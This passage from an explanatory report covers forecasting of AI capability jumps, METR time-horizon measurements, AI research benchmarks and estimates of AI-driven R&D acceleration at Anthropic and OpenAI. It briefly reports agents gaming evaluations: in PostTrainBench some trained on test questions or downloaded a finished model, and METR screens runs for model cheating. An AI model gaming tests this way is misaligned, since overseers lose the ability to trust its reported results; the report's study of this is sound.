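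The evidence in the metric dispute is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many published capability jumps came from how the results were scored, but later experiments found jumps that did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Forecasts from much smaller models

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own computer code, using this equation:

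L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately.

OpenAI also predicted a measure of ability, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This time the smaller models had used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Staff left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded their predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

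The thousandfold extrapolation worked on an ability that the small models already had to some degree, because OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. This method can forecast a rise in success rate from 1 to 50 per cent, but not when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model has solved. A warning would be most valuable for those problems.

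The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which OpenAI says performance is hard to predict. The model reads about a bet and its result, then judges whether taking the bet was a good decision given what the person knew beforehand. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have given GPT-4 a very low score, but GPT-4 reversed it.

Outside OpenAI, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such extrapolation can go in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They measured how often each model in Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems. They then held out the model trained with the most compute and tried to forecast its score from the others. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the data included models trained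 with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Without such models, the error grew and the fitted curve became unstable.

They also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. The fitted relationship was then stable even with models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target model. However, its forecasts were no better overall, and the equation requires the target model's own probability for the reference solution, which a forecaster would have to predict first.

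### Revealing an ability early

Forecasting an ability requires a different method when models still perform at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning to make the ability appear in smaller models. *Fine-tuning* means giving a finished model extra training on examples of one task. A model that fails a task when only prompted may succeed after fine-tuning, and training on more examples allows weaker models to succeed.

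Snell and colleagues measured this effect on copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. They fine-tuned the copies on varying numbers of examples and, for each number, recorded the pretraining loss at which the ability appeared. Then they fitted a curve and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model could do the task without fine-tuning. They checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

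Snell and colleagues' forecasts came close on all four tests. The researchers then removed the most advanced copies to see how early they could have forecast successfully. For MMLU, they could have done so with models that used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense questions. In mathematics, one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded, so the lead there is less dependable than it may appear from a single number.

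Snell and colleagues also made one forecast about an ability that had not yet appeared. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues predicted the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

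Fine-tuning is the most useful of these methods for predicting when an ability will first appear, but a developer must know which ability to look for and have examples to train on. This is easy for exam questions but harder for setting the direction of a research project, where few good examples exist and people disagree about which are good. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

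### Trends across public models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They trained no models themselves. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and three underlying scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent alone.

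They then related these scores to harder tasks with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·S))

S stands for the underlying scores, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. The curve is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The steep part can look like a jump when only five models are spread over a huge range of sizes, but its shape becomes visible with dozens of models.

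To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, often when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. Ruan and colleagues also published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. These predictions held up, and because they were made in advance, they are much better evidence than a curve fitted to known results.

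The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from much weaker models. The forecast weighted programming scores heavily, which suggests they are worth watching for signs of more general agent ability.

However, the curve predicts a strong model's score on a harder test from its scores on standard tests. It shows what a model at a certain general level can do, but not when a model will reach that level. For an untrained model, a developer first has to predict the standard scores from training compute. That works within a family of models, where each doubling of compute brings a fairly constant gain. During an intelligence explosion, AI would be changing how much ability developers get from their compute, so this first prediction would be the less reliable of the two.

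### Changes inside the model

Some abilities depend on an internal structure that forms before performance improves, so a developer could look for that structure as an early warning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism that all-or-nothing metrics can make gradual improvement look sudden, so it recommends continuous measurements of what happens inside a model. It still reports abrupt changes in small transformers.

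*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most careful test of whether a model's internal structure can give warning of a new ability. Howe studied induction, the simple ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" appears once and the model later reads "Ada", it predicts "Lovelace". To do this, a model first forms a component that tracks which token came before each token, and this component can be present while the ability is still absent.

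Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting values. The component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, about 15 per cent of the run, and its timing almost perfectly predicted which models would acquire the ability first. An alarm using training loss ranked the models equally well but went off only about 50 steps beforehand, when the change had practically begun. In two further tests, Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 cases.

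He then tried to make the alarm fail by designing an artificial language in which the component was useful for another purpose, and training ten models that could not learn induction. The alarm went off for all ten. A stricter version, which also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms. A warning sign that works very well under some conditions can therefore be useless under others, and developers would not find this out unless they tested it on models that never acquire the ability.

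The method also depends on knowing the mechanism behind an ability. Researchers understand induction well, but nobody has identified the internal parts that would let a model choose a good research project. A 15 per cent lead in a three-month training run would be about two weeks, enough time to pause the run but not to pass a law.

Chance also limits how well capability jumps can be predicted. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models of the same size with different random starting values. Only some of the smaller models learned a simple repetition task, while all ten models at 160 and 410 million parameters learned it. Larger models also acquired abilities earlier on average, but the timing still varied. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so even a correct forecast of the average could be wrong about when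 that model will acquire an ability.

### How far ahead the methods reach

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses stand-in measurements that change more predictably than test scores. It extrapolates them from the early part of a training run to about four times the compute in pretraining and nearly twice in post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the score that developers can expect to reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. Its estimates had a calibration error of only 2.2 per cent when tested outside the range of the original data.

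| Method | What it forecasts | Reach | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pass rate on programming problems | 1,000 times the compute | Small models sometimes succeed |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) | Pass rate on mathematics problems | About 100 times | Smaller models in the same family |
| Snell and colleagues | First appearance of an ability | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Training examples for the task |
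| *Proxy Metrics* | Later progress in the same run | About 4 times in pretraining, nearly 2 in post-training | A stand-in that follows the ability |
| Howe | When induction appears | About 15% of a run | A known internal mechanism |

If a developer's largest training run uses four times as much compute each year, a method that can predict across a thousandfold increase in compute gives five years of warning, and one that can predict across a hundredfold increase gives a little over three. Snell's method gives between about six months and a year. Warnings are longest for abilities that small models already show and much shorter for new abilities.

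Faster progress would shorten all of these warning times. If AI-written improvements to algorithms had the same effect as quadrupling compute every five weeks, the best of Snell's forecasts would come only about five weeks before the jump. This assumes that the old relationship between loss and ability would still hold, which is doubtful when the algorithms are changing so quickly.

### Three sources of surprise

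All of these forecasts concern surprises from scale, meaning larger models and more data with broadly the same methods, and their record is fairly good. Developers can forecast loss very well, and they can often forecast abilities that have started to show. For abilities on which models still score at chance, a few methods can predict improvement a short way ahead, but no one has tested them on a leading model.

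A new training method is harder to foresee. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an opinion piece from around the start of 2025, says there was arguably one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. This was reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out on the way to an answer. A scaling curve for GPT-4-style models could not have shown when someone would make this method work, or how much it would help.

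Once a method exists, forecasting becomes possible again. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much stronger ones would gain from *chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Wei and colleagues had classed that gain as emergent because it appeared only in large models. The proxy measurements for post-training and the estimates of attainable scores also help with methods that developers already use. The invention of new methods remains unpredictable, and faster AI research would make it more frequent. If a major breakthrough normally came every two years, a tenfold speed-up would bring one about every ten weeks, leaving little time to fit a new curve before the next.

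Outsiders would have even less time, because a company normally tests a new method on small models first and may see the gain months before it applies the method to its largest model.

The third source of surprise is *latent ability*, which a model already has but testers have not yet drawn out. A test measures what a model does with one prompt, one set of tools and a fixed number of attempts. Someone who finds a better combination can produce an apparent jump without changing the model. Chain-of-thought prompting did this for mathematical word problems, which researchers had thought were beyond language models that had only been pretrained.

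More attempts alone can greatly increase a model's chance of solving a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a test with one attempt will almost always record a failure, but a thousand attempts will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If a program can check the code automatically, the user can discard the failures. A lot of AI research is work of this kind, so a single-attempt score could badly understate how much a company with plenty of chips could get out of a model.

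A model's success rate over many attempts may also help predict what it will learn from further training. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen, so problems that a model solves once in a thousand tries are natural candidates for the next round. However, none of these studies tested whether the success rate predicts what reinforcement learning will achieve.

Fine-tuning is another way to look for latent ability, but its results are hard to interpret. Snell and colleagues do not know whether it brings out an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one. For a safety test, the difference may not matter much. If a few hundred examples can make a model good at something dangerous, anyone who can fine-tune it can have that ability now, regardless of how the model scored when it was only prompted. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because different examples might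 have worked.

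## Tests of how well AI does AI research

Forecasts of an ability depend on having a good test of it. The most widely used measure of the ability that drives the feedback loop is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR wanted to express AI ability in human terms, because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score of 70 per cent what a system could do at work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

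METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

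Next, METR runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. If h is one hour and s is 1, the system succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

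The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long people take, and AI agents usually finish the same task several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. When METR's estimate for GPT-5 was a little over two hours, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced colleague could do.

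### The trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table gives five of its results. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
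| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. It doubled every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. These figures depend partly on which tasks METR uses. With the older, smaller set, the last two would be 165 and 109 days.

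*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours twenty months later would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks.

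Doubling an AI's time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This probably made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. It can't explain the pace since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already over 30 minutes, and the horizon rose twelvefold in the year between that model and Opus 4.6.

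### Why measurement is getting harder

METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. By early 2026 few such tasks were left, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings of task length, more than a year of progress at the recent pace, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether progress had sped up over the previous few months.

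Longer tasks would help, but METR needs to know how long people take to complete them. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, an equally demanding test a year later would need 32,000 hours of human work, with each attempt lasting two working months.

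Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that, for recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and can double the 80 per cent horizon. METR also has to check for runs in which a model cheated, first with software and then with human reviewers. A full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't have the staff to test every model. As of May 2026, it had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

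Horizons also vary widely with the kind of task. MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. One likely reason is that agents can keep checking their work against an exact specification. AI companies may also have trained their models on similar tasks.

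### Research problems with a score

Some of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts when given two hours per problem. The experts were ahead at eight hours and kept improving with more time.

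The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these achieved almost nothing, but a few were very good. One problem was to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that runs directly on a chip. Two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who tried the problem.

By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. RE-Bench scores had become harder to interpret because the tasks are public. Leaving out all public tasks cuts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, mainly because the model scores highly on RE-Bench. It may have learned from published solutions, or it may be better at AI research than at other software work. The second explanation would matter more for self-improvement, but this comparison can't distinguish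 between the two.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger part of the process. An agent gets a small base model, one advanced chip and ten hours to train the model to do as well as possible on a given test. It can search the web and must choose its own data and method. The best agent in the paper scored about 23 per cent on average, compared with 51 per cent for the versions trained by the models' own developers. The developers had far more time and computing power, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

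AI agents have also done well on safety problems that people already knew how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten such problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is a stronger result than speeding up code, because the agents had to devise methods as well as carry them out. But people chose the problems and defined success, and agents that can easily test many methods have an advantage over people who propose a few.

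### Help for people doing research

A different kind of test measures how much faster people work with AI. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

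The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and to developers who knew their code well enough that AI had less to offer. Their mistake about their own speed is less dated. After hours of working with the tools, they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a good reason to be sceptical when staff at AI companies estimate how much faster AI makes them.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4 per cent less, though both margins of error included zero. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it thinks the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to speed up the work. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference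 to the other five. If the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the study will find no gain. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task was a less useful measure than before.

METR's newest approach is to compare people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is close to the experiment that would help most with the growth models, because it measures how much a better AI model adds to research effort. But so far it is a pilot with only one task, which has a clear score.

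### Work that passes the test but is not good enough

Automatic scoring can make AI look more useful than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, an agent has to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and its code must pass tests written for the original fix. METR asked maintainers of such projects to review code that had passed, and its *Notes* report that they would have rejected about half of it. An agent that scores 70 per cent on the benchmark might therefore produce acceptable code only about 35 per cent of the time.

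METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found similar problems on 18 real tasks. Agents often wrote code that worked but had too few tests, bad formatting or generally poor quality. Most of these faults are easy to fix, and an agent might do so if a person pointed them out, so the rejection rate overstates how much of the work is wasted. But someone still has to read the code, and a benchmark score doesn't include the time that takes.

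The gap had not closed by late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, he finds that the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' general scores instead of using METR measurements, which adds a good deal of error. But even if his conversion were wrong by a factor of five, the benchmark horizons would still be more than six times as long as those for everyday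 research at the companies.

The trend is still meaningful. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If horizons on messy work are a thirtieth as long but grow at the same rate, they are about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam disputes that they grow at the same rate, because the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks suggest.

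### Choosing what to work on

METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

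TASTE tests how well AI can decide what deserves an experiment, one of the most important judgements in research. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

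With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent is about nine more correct answers than guessing would give, which could almost be luck. So the November results do not show that models got worse at this, but they also show no sign of the rapid improvement that the same companies' models made in programming and mathematics. The test also treats the experts' opinions as correct, although some proposals they rejected might have worked.

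Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. They also describe an automated system that produced its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But they also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, even though debugging has a clear right answer.

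AI may learn to predict the results of experiments more easily than to judge research proposals, because an experiment eventually produces an answer that developers can train on. Proposals rarely get such an answer, and when they do, it may take years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

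However, how easy work is to check does not fully explain where AI does well. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple features of METR's tasks that would predict AI's success, but found little. That may be because METR chose only tasks that a program can score, so the tasks hardly differ in how easy they are to check, which seems to be the feature that matters most. The debugging failures are stronger evidence that ease of checking is not the full explanation.

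### What this means for full automation

Weak judgement slows research more when each experiment takes more computing. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. If its researchers choose ideas that work one time in five, they get 20 successes. An AI system whose ideas work one time in twenty gets five, however many copies of it the company runs. But if each experiment takes a few minutes on one chip, the AI can try thousands of ideas and do better than the researchers despite its poor choices. People should therefore remain important for longest in planning the largest training runs, where each mistake wastes the most computing.

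METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks. It based this finding mainly on a version of the NanoGPT contest with a limited computing budget. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain.

The same pattern could make AI better at improving the capabilities of AI systems than their safety. The speed of a training program is easy to measure. Progress on some safety problems is too, as the experiment with ten alignment failures shows, but others concern behaviour that nobody has yet learned to measure, so researchers have to rely on the kind of judgement that TASTE tests.

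If poor judgement is the main obstacle to full automation, an improvement in AI's judgement would be one of the most useful warnings. Existing tests would probably not detect a small improvement. On a test with 92 pairs, chance typically moves a model's score by about five percentage points, so a rise from 60 to 65 per cent would be weak evidence of improvement. Detecting a rise of that size reliably would take several hundred pairs with expert ratings, which would still be much cheaper than timing people on tasks that last for months.

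## What measurements inside AI companies show

An outside test can measure how well a model solves a fixed problem, but not how much faster the company that built it now works. Measuring that requires the company's own records of its code, experiments, staff and models, including unreleased ones. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of these records, and Anthropic showed METR many more.

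### Shares of code and research

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

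That is a steep rise in six months, but a 26 per cent share would not speed up research much by itself. If people led as much work as before and Claude's share was additional, the total would be about 35 per cent larger. The true effect could be greater, because this estimate leaves out Claude's help with research that people lead. The share of code that Claude writes, by contrast, can overstate the speed-up. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900 that make little difference, Claude writes 90 per cent of the code but the company has hardly sped up.

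OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes similar changes. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder tasks, and the agents were succeeding at those tasks more often. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads one of OpenAI's charts as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. OpenAI also judged that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

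OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added measures of how researchers divide their time and the company's own capability index.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

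The *labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers do their work with AI's help. It is easily confused with the *progress speed-up*, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance overall. The progress speed-up is normally much smaller because progress also depends on chips.

Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, worked out what labour uplift this implies. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with code:

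research output = code^½ × other work^½

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This result hardly depends on σ, the ease with which code can replace other work. The table gives the results of Kwa's equations for three values of σ.

| σ | How many times faster coding is | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
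| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and spend their time on something else. They must then be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code in the little time they spend on it. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output.

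This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (margin of error 1.2 to 2.6). If the extra lines added nothing, the eightfold rise in code was really 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to 2.1. People also ask AI for code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, suggested that after adjusting for both wordiness and low-value code, the real increase might be only about 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift 1.6. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances their research, but some may write more code because it has become more fun.

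Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the spring. Kwa argues that wordier code can't explain much of the later rise, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift is about 2.5, which seems reasonable for the spring.

The method works less well for the 45-fold figure in Anthropic's filing, because the result depends more on σ. The uplift would be 3.7 with σ at 0.5, 6.7 with σ at 1, and 12 with σ at 2. Counting lines of code has therefore become less informative as AI has written more of them.

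### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the progress speed-up itself, using the capabilities of successive models. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

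The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices use a statistical method that estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect their tests. This is useful for comparisons over several years, because developers replace old benchmarks that have become too easy. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so AECI scores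 are not comparable with ordinary ECI scores.

METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so METR could include models that Anthropic never released. It found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the pace also depends on how the analyst spaces the tasks by difficulty. Recent gains look large if the newest tasks are assumed to be much harder than the older ones, and ordinary if they are assumed to be only a little harder. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. On AECI alone, a reader could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had hardly increased or that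 it had nearly tripled.

Most of the METR team nevertheless judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence they could not publish. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the conclusion may not carry over to more complex work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

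### A single jump?

Much of the debate is about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored about eight AECI points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd equates the gain to about six months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's estimates at the time depended heavily on this model. A new trend starting with Opus 4.5 would be 1.9 times as steep as the old one, and one starting with Opus 4.6 would be 4.3 times as steep. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend.

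Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. No company can keep making its models five times larger every few months. AI's help looked too small to explain the jump. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold labour uplift, but the Redwood Research analyst Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 1.6, which Todd estimated would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, gives the same figure of 1.6 for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

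Later models make it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. If progress had returned to its old pace afterward, the next models' scores should have followed a line parallel to the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models could fit this pattern but the unreleased ones do not. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

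Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay used Claude to refit METR's chart and got a good match with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos Preview to affect research, raised the figure to 1.69. These are rough fits to a handful of points. A jump that has already happened adds nothing to next year's progress, so anyone extrapolating the trend should perhaps use 1.6 instead of 1.9.

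### More chips, better test preparation or a late start

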